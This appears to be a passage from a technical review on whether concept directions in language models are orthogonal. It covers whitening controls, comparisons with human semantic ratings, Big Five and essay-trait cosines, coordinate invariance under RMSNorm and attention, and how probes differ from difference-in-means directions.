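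The first result for shuffled vectors supports the critics. Shuffling gives every category an arbitrary set of vectors, but the words for "mammal" are still a subset of the words for "animal". Park and colleagues show that this is enough to produce orthogonality. Suppose the parent category has N words, n of which also belong to the child, and all the word vectors are orthogonal and of length 1. If each category's vector is the average of its word vectors, child · parent and parent · parent both equal 1/N, so (child − parent) · parent = 0. In the bleggs example, n = 1 and N = 3.

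Drawing a separate 70 per cent sample of words for each category breaks the subset relation, and real categories still do better than shuffled ones. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the orthogonality reflects meaning. Lee and colleagues' objection to the random parent does not apply to this control, but the control does not isolate orthogonality. If the words are orthogonal and the child has half as many as the parent, the expected cosine is −0.24, and the whole departure from zero comes from sampling noise in the parent's vector. Real categories have less of this noise because their words share a direction. The control therefore tests both whether categories have directions and whether those directions are orthogonal in the predicted way. Real categories pass both tests, and shuffled ones fail the first.

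The results for sibling categories, such as birds and mammals, are easier to interpret. With the real vectors, categories close together in WordNet had high cosines. When the vectors were shuffled, parents and children still overlapped because they shared words, but siblings were nearly orthogonal. So the whitened space does contain structure that comes from meaning, and the difference from the shuffled control is clearest where related concepts overlap.

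Near-zero causal inner products are therefore weak evidence that a model represents two concepts separately, unless shuffled or random categories give clearly different values. The definition of causal separability does not depend on those tests. It specifies exactly which changes in the output should leave which others unaffected, and at the last layer anyone can check this word by word.

### Language pairs and concepts without word pairs

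In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 28 pairs of languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They accept the criticism that whitening can produce near-orthogonality by itself, and look at which directions depart from it. Most directions whose language pairs had no language in common were nearly orthogonal to each other, and the exceptions followed known relationships between languages. For example, the Italian-to-Portuguese direction partly separated French text from Spanish.

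They also found that the four Germanic languages form a simplex. This is less informative, since categories of toasters and penguins do too, but they report that more similar languages are closer together within it. Adding a language's steering vector shifted the log odds of individual words in the expected direction but gave little control over the text the models then generated.

All this work depends on concepts that a single token can express. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that the untruth of "The earth is flat" doesn't come from any single token. Even simple pairs can be ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" differ in gender but are also neighbouring cards in a deck. Nguyen and Leng instead take the differences between activations for contrasting prompts, scale each difference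 to the same length and add them up. This method works at any layer and for concepts such as truthfulness.

Nguyen and Leng tried their method with both ordinary and whitened lengths in two LLaMA-2 chat models and got almost the same directions. They attribute this to the models' embedding vectors, which vary by similar amounts in most directions, so whitening changes little. But whitening in their method changes only the weight each difference gets in the sum and leaves its direction unchanged, so close agreement was likely anyway. A drawback of the greater flexibility is that their framework, which defines a concept simply as a unit vector, no longer predicts that separable concepts are orthogonal.

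Whitening the vocabulary also gives no inner product for the middle layers, where most concept directions come from. Park and colleagues call the geometry of those layers an important open question. Warmth and empathy look causally separable, yet their directions in Qwen3-8B have a high cosine. That is an ordinary cosine between directions extracted from whole stories, so it isn't evidence for or against the theory.

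## The case that directions mirror how concepts are related

Kozlowski and Boutyline argue that the overlaps between concept directions follow human associations. If people tend to think of beautiful things as soft, for example, the beautiful end of a model's beautiful–ugly direction should lean towards the soft end of its soft–hard direction. The idea comes from research on older word vectors. Boutyline had earlier tracked how the link between gender and intelligence changed in American print by measuring the angle between the two directions in word vectors from successive periods. In April 2026, Kozlowski and Boutyline published a test of the idea on the middle layers of language models.

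### Thirty-two scales and 1,750 people

Since the 1950s, psychologists have measured such associations by asking people to rate words on scales between two opposites. They found that ratings on many scales vary mostly along three dimensions: evaluation (good–bad), potency (strong–weak) and activity (active–passive). Kozlowski and Boutyline used data from a modern repeat of one of these studies, in which 1,750 people, roughly representative of the United States, rated 360 words such as "army" and "city". On average, 24 people rated each word on each scale.

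Twenty of the scales date from 1958, when psychologists chose them to cover as wide a range of meaning as possible. The new survey added sixteen for social qualities, such as equal–unequal. Kozlowski and Boutyline dropped four scales that nearly duplicated others, which left 32. Human–machine, for instance, was too close to natural–artificial, and keeping both would have added a high cosine but little evidence.

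For every pair of scales, they then compared the correlation between people's ratings across the 360 words with the cosine between the model's two semantic axes, each built from ten antonym pairs. The cosines tracked the correlations closely in Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters, and results were similar in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 32 billion. The method does not force this match, because the ratings aren't used to build the axes. The projections of individual words onto each axis also correlated with their average ratings, above 0.3 on every scale and above 0.8 on the best ones.

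Kozlowski and Boutyline also correlated the words' projections on each pair of axes. For axes a and b, this correlation is

aᵀCb / √(aᵀCa × bᵀCb),

where C is the covariance matrix of the 360 words' activations. If the words varied equally in every direction, the formula would reduce to the cosine. Since they don't, it depends partly on which words the survey happened to include. The cosine does not involve the 360 words at all, which makes it the harder test, and the model's axes passed both.

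### How large the overlaps are

Principal component analysis gives a rough measure of these cosines. The first three components explained more than 45 per cent of the variance of the 32 axes in the 3B model, and more than 33 per cent in the 70B model. If the axes were orthogonal, any three components would explain 9.4 per cent. If they were random, the first three would explain 10 to 11 per cent, because the analysis picks out the largest components.

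These shares set a minimum for the typical cosine. Scale every axis to length 1 and put all the cosines in a 32 × 32 grid. The grid's eigenvalues, divided by 32, are the components' shares, and the squared eigenvalues add up to the sum of all the squared cosines. In the 3B model, the three largest eigenvalues total at least 0.45 × 32 = 14.4, so their squares add up to at least 14.4²/3, or 69. The squares of the other 29 add up to at least 11. Subtracting 32 for the cosine of each axis with itself leaves 48, shared among 992 ordered pairs, so the root-mean-square cosine is at least

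√(48/992) = 0.22.

The same calculation gives 0.15 for the 70B model. Both figures are at least 12 times the chance level, but the corresponding angles, 77 and 82 degrees, are still close to perpendicular. An advocate of near-independence could accept these numbers and add that the overlap is smaller in the wider model, as the toy models of superposition would suggest. The two sides therefore disagree less about the size of the cosines than about whether their pattern means anything.

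Kozlowski and Boutyline tested whether the model's three leading components capture the same variation as the survey's. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of each set of components that correlate most strongly with each other. The correlations were high for all three dimensions. With only 32 scales, squared correlations would average about 0.1 even if the two sets were unrelated. When the components were compared individually, only the first matched closely, and it ran from good to bad in both the survey and the models.

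Evaluation alone may therefore produce most of the fit. Suppose each axis consists of an evaluation part and a part unrelated to any other axis. If beautiful–ugly and wise–foolish each have a cosine of 0.6 with evaluation, they have a cosine of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with each other. If people's ratings follow the same rule, the cosines will track the correlations across all 496 pairs, even if the model has captured only which end of each scale people prefer. The match between the three-dimensional spaces is evidence against this extreme case. A more direct test would remove evaluation from both the ratings and the axes and check whether the remaining cosines still track the remaining correlations.

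### Why overlap might be useful

Kozlowski and Boutyline follow a 1986 argument by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues that overlap between concepts lets a network generalise, whereas the capacity arguments count every overlap as a source of error. Take the toy directions for warmth (4, 3), empathy (3, 4) and formality (−3, 4). Suppose a later layer has learned from warm letters to make a friendly closing line more likely, and detects warmth with the weights (4, 3)/25. The warmth vector gives a response of 1, the empathy vector 24/25 = 0.96, and the formality vector 0. The layer will therefore make a friendly closing line more likely in empathetic letters too, without having learned anything about them. If warmth and empathy were orthogonal, it would have to learn this separately.

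Both arguments concern the overlap between two concepts' representation vectors, as measured by their dot product. Overlap leads the model to infer one concept from the other, which helps when that inference is usually right and hurts when it is usually wrong. Training should therefore keep the overlaps that reflect real associations and reduce the rest. Prieto and colleagues found helpful overlaps between related words in small networks, which fits this account.

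A purely linear network shows how correlated concepts can come to share a direction when dimensions are scarce. Suppose it has to compress the strengths of warmth, empathy and formality into two numbers and then reconstruct them. All three vary equally, warmth and empathy have a correlation of 0.8, and formality is independent of both. If formality has a variance of 1, the sum of warmth and empathy has a variance of 1.8 and their difference has a variance of 0.2 (both scaled to unit length). The network reconstructs the strengths most accurately by discarding the difference, so warmth and empathy end up with the same direction and formality is at right angles to it. With a third dimension, all three could be at right angles to one another. The theory thus predicts that a model short of dimensions will keep broad associations and lose fine distinctions between closely related concepts, which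 researchers can test.

### A thousand concepts from stories

Scherbakov and colleagues report a much larger set of angles, although they have no survey to compare them with. In Qwen3-8B, warmth has a cosine of 0.943 with empathy, 0.887 with emotional availability and 0.850 with care, all far above warmth's median of 0.163. The cosines decline gradually, with no gap separating warmth-like concepts from the rest.

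Even directions this close passed the researchers' test for whether two directions are distinct, which compares the distance between them with the noise in each estimate. The sine of the angle between the warmth and empathy directions is 0.33. The typical split-half agreement implies noise of about 0.07 in a direction estimated from the full set of stories, so the distance between the two is about four and a half times that noise.

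This test covers only sampling noise. The direction for a single concept typically differs by about 30 degrees depending on which of the two models wrote the stories, while the directions for warmth and empathy differ by only 19. Each model wrote half the stories in the full set, so its writing habits should affect both directions similarly and can't easily explain the gap between them. But because the directions depend on which model wrote the stories, it is uncertain whether the model being studied has two directions 19 degrees apart, or whether the angle would change with stories from a third model.

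The researchers linked each direction and its reverse to their nearest neighbours, then used an algorithm to find clusters. Within the fifteen clusters they named, the average cosine ranged from 0.38 for "creativity and imagination" to 0.76 for "cooperation and compromise". Random sets of the same size averaged about 0.07. The gap is partly due to the algorithm choosing members for their high cosines. That selection does not explain the content of the clusters, which often cut across the researchers' own categories. "Getting it right", for example, includes correct code and passing tests alongside conscientiousness and reliability.

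The researchers also looked for *modes*, the directions that account for as much as possible of all 1,036 concept directions. In Qwen3-8B, six modes account for 64 per cent, but reaching 90 per cent takes 46. The table gives the matching modes in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Mode | Share | A strongly aligned concept | Cosine with the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence (good–bad) | 22.8% | Earning trust vs breaking trust | 0.90 |
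| Order and boundaries | 12.6% | Protocols vs improvisation | 0.81 |
| Authenticity | 10.0% | Authenticity vs inauthenticity | 0.76 |
| Self-expansion | 6.2% | Influence-seeking vs influence-avoidance | 0.74 |
| Epistemic humility | 5.8% | Admitting uncertainty vs feigning certainty | 0.69 |
| Traditionalism | 3.7% | Conformity vs independence | 0.64 |

As in the survey, the largest mode runs from good to bad. This is less surprising here, because so many of the concept pairs contrast something good with something bad. To check the name "valence", the researchers subtracted the average activation for one-star Amazon reviews from the average for five-star reviews. In the middle layers, the resulting direction had a cosine of about 0.3 with the average of all the concept directions, which closely follows the largest mode. That is nearly 20 times the chance level, but the angle is still more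 than 70 degrees, so satisfaction with a product is only loosely related to the stories' contrast between good and bad.

The modes let us estimate how much of the overlap comes from valence. Scherbakov and colleagues calculate that the Qwen directions have 10.3 "effective" modes, a number defined as 1 divided by the mean squared cosine over all pairs. (Random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have about 830.) The mean squared cosine is therefore 1/10.3 = 0.097, and the root-mean-square cosine is 0.31. The valence mode has a share of 23.8 per cent in Qwen and contributes the square of that share, 0.057, to the mean squared cosine, which is more than half of the total. Removing it leaves 0.040, or a typical overlap of 0.20, which is still about 13 times the chance level.

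### Agreement between models

If the angles between directions reflect how concepts are related, they should be similar in models from different developers. Because two models' activation spaces have different coordinates, Scherbakov and colleagues could not compare directions between models directly. Instead, for each concept, they ranked the other 1,035 by cosine similarity within each model and compared the rankings. The median rank correlation among Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B was 0.987. The six leading modes also appeared in the same order in all three.

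Agreement was highest for social concepts such as active listening, at more than 0.994, and lower for procedural ones, such as working backward from a goal (0.896) and giving an exact solution instead of a numerical estimate (0.868). The directions for these two procedural concepts were also among those that changed most when the researchers presented the same stories in a different format. The geometry thus seems most stable for concepts about emotions and conduct towards other people, and least stable for concepts about how someone works out and presents an answer.

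However, all three models processed the same two million stories. If warm characters in those stories are usually empathetic, every model that represents both qualities will show the overlap. High agreement between the models shows that the angles are not accidents of one model's training, but not how much of the pattern comes from the models and how much from the stories. Computing the same cosines from word counts, without a language model, would give a baseline.

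In *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry* (July 2026), LeVi, David and Fomin got different results from two models. They put the same question, such as whether the object can be found in the desert, before the names of 80 objects. They then split the objects by the model's yes or no answer and subtracted one group's average activation from the other's. A second question was about the ocean, and a third was about Bob, who "rode a desert animal in Egypt".

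| Pair of directions | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Bob and desert | −0.044 | 0.467 |
| Bob and ocean | 0.056 | 0.241 |
| Desert and ocean | 0.430 | 0.358 |

The Bob and desert directions are nearly orthogonal in Llama but overlap considerably in Gemma. Part of the difference may be due to noise or to the objects themselves. The error rates LeVi and colleagues publish imply that Llama answered yes to the Bob question for only 8 of the 80 objects, and Gemma for 13. Directions estimated from so few examples are unreliable, as the eight-story samples in Feature Stories showed, and this noise pulls cosines towards zero. The Bob direction also represents a whole situation rather than a single quality, so a model can represent it in more than one way.

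The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the view that angles mirror meaning, because the two models agree on it. LeVi and colleagues chose 20 desert objects, 20 ocean objects and 40 neutral ones. If a model sorted them the same way, the "desert" and "ocean" labels would have a correlation of −0.33, but the cosines between the two directions are clearly positive. One possible reason is that they read the activations at the last layer, just before the model answers. Both directions run from objects that get a "no" to objects that get a "yes", so they may share a part that represents the answer. If so, the Bob and desert directions in Llama should also overlap, but they don't.

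### Essay traits and the scores behind them

Chi and colleagues report some of the highest average cosines in this literature. For each of eight essay questions, they averaged the cosines between the trend directions for different traits, such as content, organisation and language. The average was above 0.8 in all three models for five of the questions. For the other three, it varied between models, from about 0.6 to above 0.85. These directions come from single attention heads, whose outputs have only 128 numbers in Llama-2-7B, but the chance level is still only 0.09.

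Chi and colleagues conclude that the traits are not independent when people judge essays, because an essay that does well on one trait tends to do well on others. They take the lower averages, such as Qwen3-8B's on the seventh question, as signs that a model distinguishes the traits more clearly.

Their choice of heads may have raised the cosines. For each question, they used the one head, out of 1,024 in Llama-2-7B, whose probes best predicted human scores on average across all traits. If good essays tend to score well on everything, a head that registers only overall quality will predict every trait fairly well, so this method will favour it. Choosing the best head for each trait separately would not solve the problem, because directions from different heads lie in different spaces and the cosine between them is meaningless. Reporting the average cosine over all heads, or over a random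 sample, would show how much the selection matters.

Correlated human scores, like stories that mix warmth with empathy, would produce high cosines even without any overlap in the model. If a head represents content and language by orthogonal vectors of equal length, and the human scores for the two have a correlation of ρ, the formula for mixed stories gives a cosine of 2ρ / (1 + ρ²). A correlation of 0.33 would give a cosine of 0.6, and a correlation of 0.56 would give 0.85, so moderate correlations could produce the whole reported range. Chi and colleagues do not report the correlations between the human scores.

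The study therefore shows that the directions mirror relations among the essays' scores. Subtracting averages would produce this result whether or not the model itself links the traits. The semantic-axes study provides stronger evidence on this point because it doesn't use the human ratings to extract the directions. An essay study could get closer to that by comparing essays that differ on one trait but have the same scores on all the others.

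### Two studies of the Big Five

Psychologists often describe personality using the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and unstable moods). They treat these as separate dimensions, although people's scores on some are correlated. Two studies extracted directions for these traits and described the results in opposite terms. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, call the directions "approximately orthogonal", while Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, call them "neither orthogonal nor independent".

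Bhandari and colleagues computed difference-in-means directions from texts high and low on each trait, and combined them across layers. They publish all ten cosines.

| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.334 | | | |
| Extraversion | 0.246 | 0.036 | | |
| Neuroticism | −0.554 | −0.411 | −0.456 | |
| Openness | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.682 | −0.479 |

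These values were measured before the researchers made any directions orthogonal. They did that only for steering, and only for pairs that overlapped strongly, because doing it for all five directions weakened the steering. The values are harder to compare with other results because the researchers rescaled every coordinate of the activations to the same variance before subtracting, which changes angles.

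They also report that three principal components explain 93 to 96 per cent of the variance among the five directions in four models, and take this as a sign that personality occupies a small shared space. The figure is less striking than it sounds, because subtracting the average of five directions leaves at most four components. Three would therefore explain 75 per cent of the variance even if the traits were orthogonal.

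Feng and colleagues used Anthropic's persona-vector method on Qwen2.5-7B, with a separate vector for each end of each trait, such as "calm" and "nervous" for neuroticism. They describe no step that makes the vectors orthogonal, and some vectors from different traits are far from orthogonal. Calm has a cosine of 0.751 with dependable and −0.714 with careless, and nervous has a cosine of 0.601 with careless. All three pairs overlap more than conscientiousness and neuroticism do in the other study. Feng and colleagues acknowledge these correlations and attribute them to patterns and stereotypes in the training text. They also use a steering test of the outgoing and compassionate vectors to argue for independence.

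The two studies therefore differ more in their descriptions than in their measurements. Both found a negative relation between conscientiousness and neuroticism. The high cosine between extraversion and openness in the first study also fits psychological research, which has found that these traits are correlated in people.

Valence could explain much of this too. In the table above, the four traits that most people consider desirable all have negative cosines with neuroticism. Their cosines with each other are positive, except for one that is close to zero. A single good–bad dimension would produce the same signs. It would also explain why calm goes with dependable and nervous with careless.

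A general preference for good things over bad ones would not explain why Feng and colleagues found a cosine of 0.635 between outgoing and careless. Outgoing is usually praise and careless is usually criticism, so such a preference would lower the cosine. They suggest that the model has picked up a stereotype of outgoing people as impulsive and inattentive to detail. This overlap is therefore better evidence that directions mirror specific human associations. But Bhandari and colleagues found a cosine of only 0.036 between extraversion and conscientiousness, so the stereotype may be specific to one model or to the prompts that Feng and colleagues used.

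## The case that cosine alone cannot answer the question

The cosine between two concept directions depends on what kind of vector a researcher compares and on the coordinates that describe the activations. The linear representation hypothesis specifies neither. In September 2026, Yao and colleagues argued that the angle is therefore often not a fact about the model, though the arguments for near-independence and for entanglement both treat it as one.

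### The same model in different coordinates

Suppose someone replaces every activation f at one layer with Af, where A is an invertible matrix. If they also replace the next layer's weights W with WA⁻¹, that layer computes WA⁻¹Af = Wf, exactly as before. (Real language models also normalise their activations, which restricts the choice of A.)

The difference between two activations then changes from v to Av. A probe vector w has to become (A⁻¹)ᵀw, because this keeps its readings the same:

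((A⁻¹)ᵀw) · (Av) = wᵀA⁻¹Av = w · v.

In the toy example, which has directions for warmth and empathy and their exact probes, we can apply a linear map A that turns each activation (x, y) into ((4x − 3y)/7, (−3x + 4y)/7).

| Vector | Old coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, representation | (4, 3) | (1, 0) |
| Empathy, representation | (3, 4) | (0, 1) |
| Warmth, probe | (4, −3)/7 | (1, 0) |
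| Empathy, probe | (−3, 4)/7 | (0, 1) |

The cosine between the representation vectors falls from 0.96 to 0 and the cosine between the probes rises from −0.96 to 0, but every reading stays the same. Other choices of A could give the two representation vectors any angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees.

Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the coordinate changes they survive. "Rotation" here includes reflection.

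| Change of coordinates | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | Equal offsets, probe readings, which vectors lie in a given plane |
| Rotation and uniform scaling | All of the above, plus cosines and principal components |
| Rotation only | All of the above, plus lengths, distances and steering strengths |

An analysis with several steps is usually only as general as its most restrictive step. Difference-in-means works in any coordinates, but comparing the results by cosine assumes that the coordinates can only be rotated or uniformly scaled. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights is even more restrictive. Changing the units of one coordinate changes which weights are penalized most, so training produces a different probe.

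Yao and colleagues also prove that no rule for converting probe vectors into differences works in every coordinate system, except the rule that turns every probe into zero. Taking the cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore requires choosing an inner product, such as the causal inner product. This is easy to overlook because software stores both vectors as lists of d numbers.

*Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* described the problem for word vectors in 2019, before current language models. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that learned vectors can have arbitrary cosines even when their dot products are unique. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) demonstrates the effect in two small image networks by stretching a hidden layer and undoing the stretch in the final classifier.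 Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two inputs' activations changed by an average of 0.13 in the network for handwritten digits and 0.05 in the one for photographs. In both networks, roughly eight of an input's ten nearest neighbours by cosine remained among its ten nearest.

### Where a language model fixes its angles

Cain's networks had only a linear classifier after the stretched layer. In most current language models, each layer first applies RMSNorm, which divides the activation by its root-mean-square size, ‖f‖/√d. If someone stretches f to Df and changes the next weights to WD⁻¹, the layer computes

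WD⁻¹Df × √d/‖Df‖ = Wf × √d/‖Df‖

instead of Wf × √d/‖f‖. The weights can absorb a constant factor, so the two agree for every activation only if ‖Df‖ is always the same multiple of ‖f‖. D must then be a rotation combined with uniform scaling, and those are exactly the changes that preserve cosines.

In real models, RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, called a gain. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that with the gains in place, the only rotations that leave such a model unchanged are those that reorder the coordinates or flip their signs. Sweeney relabelled the coordinates of seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and their output scores changed by less than 0.0002. If the gains are merged into the next weights, any rotation can leave the model unchanged. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*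 (2026) explains why. Rotation doesn't change an activation's length, so normalisation has the same effect before or after it, and the next weights can undo the rotation.

This weakens the case against cosines in the residual stream, where researchers usually extract concept directions. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) proposes that a similarity measure is meaningful only if it stays the same under every coordinate change that leaves the training objective unchanged. Cosines in the residual stream meet that condition for the linear changes considered here. Yao and colleagues also accept that the freedom they find inside attention heads does not rule out any claim about angles in the residual stream.

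The protection does not apply to activations recorded after the gains are applied. A model with a gain of 2 on some coordinate computes the same function as one with a gain of 1 and doubled weights for that coordinate in the next layer. But the activations between the gain and those weights differ, and so do their cosines.

Attention heads allow much more freedom to change vectors without changing the output. Each head computes a query vector q for the current token and a key vector k for each token it may draw information from, and uses q · k to set how much attention each token gets. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all keys by (Λ⁻¹)ᵀ leaves every q · k unchanged. For example, doubling the first coordinate of every query and halving that of every key has no effect on the output. But it turns the orthogonal keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), which have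 a cosine of −0.6.

Many models encode token positions by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates, a method called RoPE, and this narrows the choice of Λ. Yao and colleagues show that each pair can still have its own scale, which is enough to change cosines. They apply the result to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosines with other keys. In two models that compute the same function, KeyDiff could discard different tokens. They suggest comparing keys by

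(k₁ − k₂)ᵀΩ(k₁ − k₂),

where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries that occur. This is the mean squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other, and it is the same in all equivalent models.

The same reasoning applies to the outputs of attention heads. A head outputs a weighted average of *value* vectors, which the output matrix maps back to the residual stream. Multiplying the values by any invertible matrix M and the output matrix by M⁻¹ changes nothing downstream. Chi and colleagues extracted their essay-trait directions from these head outputs. An equivalent model could have those directions at right angles, as long as none is a linear combination of the others. Their high cosines therefore depend on which of the equivalent sets of weights the model has.

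### The objection that a trained model has one geometry

A defender of cosines can reply that training produces one set of weights, and the angles in those weights are real even if other weights would compute the same function. Yao and colleagues agree. They object only to treating the angles as properties of what the model computes, because the angles belong to one set of weights and the procedure that produced it. To generalize further, a researcher has to show that the angles are stable across random seeds and training runs.

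Scherbakov and colleagues nearly meet that demand for the residual stream, because their cosine rankings were almost the same across models from three developers. The shared stories could explain part of the agreement, but arbitrary coordinates would not produce it. The evidence is weaker for attention heads, because Chi and colleagues' average cosines differed between models on some essay questions.

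Stable angles would show that training tends to produce a particular arrangement of concept directions, but not that the arrangement affects the model's behaviour. Interventions can test for that effect.

### Cat and happy

Even in fixed coordinates, the angle between two concepts can differ greatly depending on whether a researcher compares their representation vectors or their probe vectors. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the concepts "cat" and "happy". Suppose their representation vectors are

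a(cat) = (1, 0) and a(happy) = (1/2, √3/2),

which have a cosine of 0.5. The probe for "cat" must have a dot product of 1 with a(cat) and 0 with a(happy), and the probe for "happy" must do the reverse. In a plane this leaves one choice for each:

b(cat) = (1, −1/√3) and b(happy) = (0, 2/√3).

The two probes have a dot product of −2/3 and each has length 2/√3, so their cosine is (−2/3)/(4/3) = −0.5. A text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 3 has the activation (3.5, 2.6), rounded to one decimal place, and applying the probes to the unrounded activation gives exactly 2 and 3. A researcher who compared the concept directions could report that the two concepts overlap, while one who compared the probes could report that they are partly opposed, although both strengths can be read from the activation without error.

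The opposite signs are no accident. In a plane, each probe is at right angles to the other concept's representation vector, so the two probes always have the negative of the representation vectors' cosine. With a third dimension that neither concept uses, the probes are no longer unique. Adding the same number s to both probes as a third coordinate leaves the readings unchanged and gives them a cosine of

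(s² − 2/3) / (s² + 4/3).

This is −0.5 at s = 0, zero at s = 0.82, and close to 1 when s is large. The cosine between two exact probes may therefore provide no information about the angle between the representation vectors.

Probe vectors and differences in means also point in very different directions in real models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), Sadeghi and Becker compared them for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. A probe that corrects for the variation within each set of texts had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference in means. The best probes separated the two sets of texts with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference in means did so with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89.

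The covariance of the activations links the two. Let v be the difference-in-means, S the covariance within each set of texts, and p the share of texts that express the concept. The discriminant probe is w = S⁻¹v, and the covariance of all the activations is Σ = S + p(1 − p)vvᵀ. It follows that

Σw = v + p(1 − p)(v · w)v,

which is a multiple of v. Multiplying the probe by the covariance therefore recovers the direction of the difference-in-means. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, checked this for 150 logistic probes in two models. The probes predict whether an activation from step-by-step reasoning would lead the model to the correct answer if inserted into a run without reasoning. The median cosine between w and Σw was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, while the median cosine between Σw and v was 0.99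 in both.

The probes were also less stable. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each one five times on overlapping sets of questions. The median cosine between the two least similar versions was 0.82 to 0.84 for the probes and 0.99 for the differences in means. Two studies of the same concept could therefore get somewhat different probe angles just because they used different questions.

Sadeghi and Becker also tested the two transformation rules by moving directions between models. They used neutral text to fit linear maps both ways between each pair of models. A difference vector goes from model A to model B through the map from A to B, but a probe has to go through the transpose of the map from B to A. Probes moved to Gemma by the correct rule kept 86 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes. Probes moved as if they were difference vectors kept at most 17 per cent, and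 one did worse than chance. The wrong rule did less damage in transfers to the other two models, where probes kept 62 to 87 per cent.

### Nearly parallel and still readable

Garg and colleagues extend the point to large numbers of concepts. Start with nearly orthogonal vectors c₁, …, cₘ of length 1, one for each concept. Add two more vectors of length 1, p and q, at right angles to each other and to all the c's. (Garg and colleagues require only near-orthogonality here too, but exact right angles simplify the algebra and use up only two dimensions.) Now set

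aᵢ = cᵢ + λp and bᵢ = cᵢ + λq.

All representation vectors share the component λp, and all probes share λq. Because p and q are orthogonal to everything else, bᵢ · aⱼ = cᵢ · cⱼ. The probes therefore work exactly as well as if the representation vectors were the c's.

The angles are completely different, though. Two representation vectors have a cosine of about λ²/(1 + λ²), and so do two probes. With λ = 10, that cosine is 0.99, while each concept's representation vector has a cosine of only 0.01 with its own probe. A researcher who measured the representation vectors would conclude that all the concepts were nearly the same, even though a later layer could read each one separately.

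Contrasting each concept with its opposite would lead to the reverse conclusion. If a₁ represents warm and a₂ represents cold, subtracting a₂ from a₁ cancels the shared part and leaves c₁ − c₂. The direction for warm versus cold would be nearly orthogonal to the one for formal versus informal, even though all four representation vectors are nearly parallel.

The price of this arrangement is length. With λ = 10, every vector is about 10 long, so noise in the activations affects the readings ten times as much as it would with probes of length 1. Garg and colleagues' limit of √(1 − 1/γ⁴) on the cosine, for vectors no longer than γ and negligible reading errors, rules this arrangement out when γ is close to 1. If readings may be off by up to ε, the limit becomes

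εγ²/(1 − ε) + √(1 − (1 − ε)²/γ⁴).

Even at γ = 1, a permitted error of 0.1 raises the limit from zero to 0.55.

The measured angles between probes and differences in means give a rough idea of how closely representation vectors can align in real models. If a concept's representation vector and probe have a dot product of 1 and a cosine of κ, their lengths multiply to 1/κ. Scaling them to equal length gives γ² = 1/κ, and with negligible error the largest possible cosine between two representation vectors is √(1 − κ²). If the fitted probes resemble the ones later layers use, which nobody has established, Sadeghi and Becker's κ values of 0.25 to 0.46 would allow cosines of up to 0.97 to 0.89, so the length limits would permit almost the whole range of angles.

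### From angles to correlations

"Independent" can also mean that two readings are statistically unrelated across a body of text. Suppose a researcher reads each activation f along two directions, w and c. If the mean activation is m, the readings have the covariance

E[(w · (f − m)) (c · (f − m))] = wᵀE[(f − m)(f − m)ᵀ]c = wᵀΣc,

where E denotes the average over texts and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, wᵀΣc / √(wᵀΣw × cᵀΣc). Kozlowski and Boutyline applied this formula to their survey words, and it reduces to the cosine when the activations vary equally in every direction. For the correlation and the cosine to agree for every pair of directions, that condition is also necessary. Agreement would mean that wᵀΣc = 0 whenever w and c are orthogonal, so Σw could have no part at right angles to w. Every vector would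 then be an eigenvector of Σ, which is possible only if all the eigenvalues are equal.

Activations in real models vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the first of two coordinates has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 1, and they are uncorrelated. The toy directions for warmth, (4, 3), and formality, (−3, 4), are orthogonal, but their readings have a correlation of

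(−48 + 12) / √(73 × 52) = −0.58.

Conversely, readings along (4, 3) and (−3, 16) are uncorrelated, although the directions have a cosine of 0.44.

Cain describes whitening the activations as one choice of coordinates among many. After whitening, the cosine between two probes equals the correlation between their readings. For two difference vectors v and u, the whitened cosine instead equals the correlation between the readings of Σ⁻¹v and Σ⁻¹u, where Σ is the covariance of the activations. Both cosines depend on the texts used to compute Σ, so whitening on news articles and on computer code can give different angles for the same model.

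Zero correlation is still weaker than independence, which requires that one reading give no information about the other. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) proves that in three or more dimensions, neither orthogonality nor independence implies the other. The paper studies image classifiers, where a concept orthogonal to the classifier's weights can still be related to its output.

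In the first half of the proof, the activation is a random point on a sphere of radius 1. The coordinate axes are orthogonal and readings along them are uncorrelated, but the readings are still dependent. Their squares sum to 1, so if the first coordinate is 0.9, the second can't exceed 0.44. RMSNorm also puts activations on a sphere before applying its gains, although this particular dependence is negligible in 4,096 dimensions. For points spread uniformly over the sphere, the squares of two coordinates have a correlation of about −0.0002.

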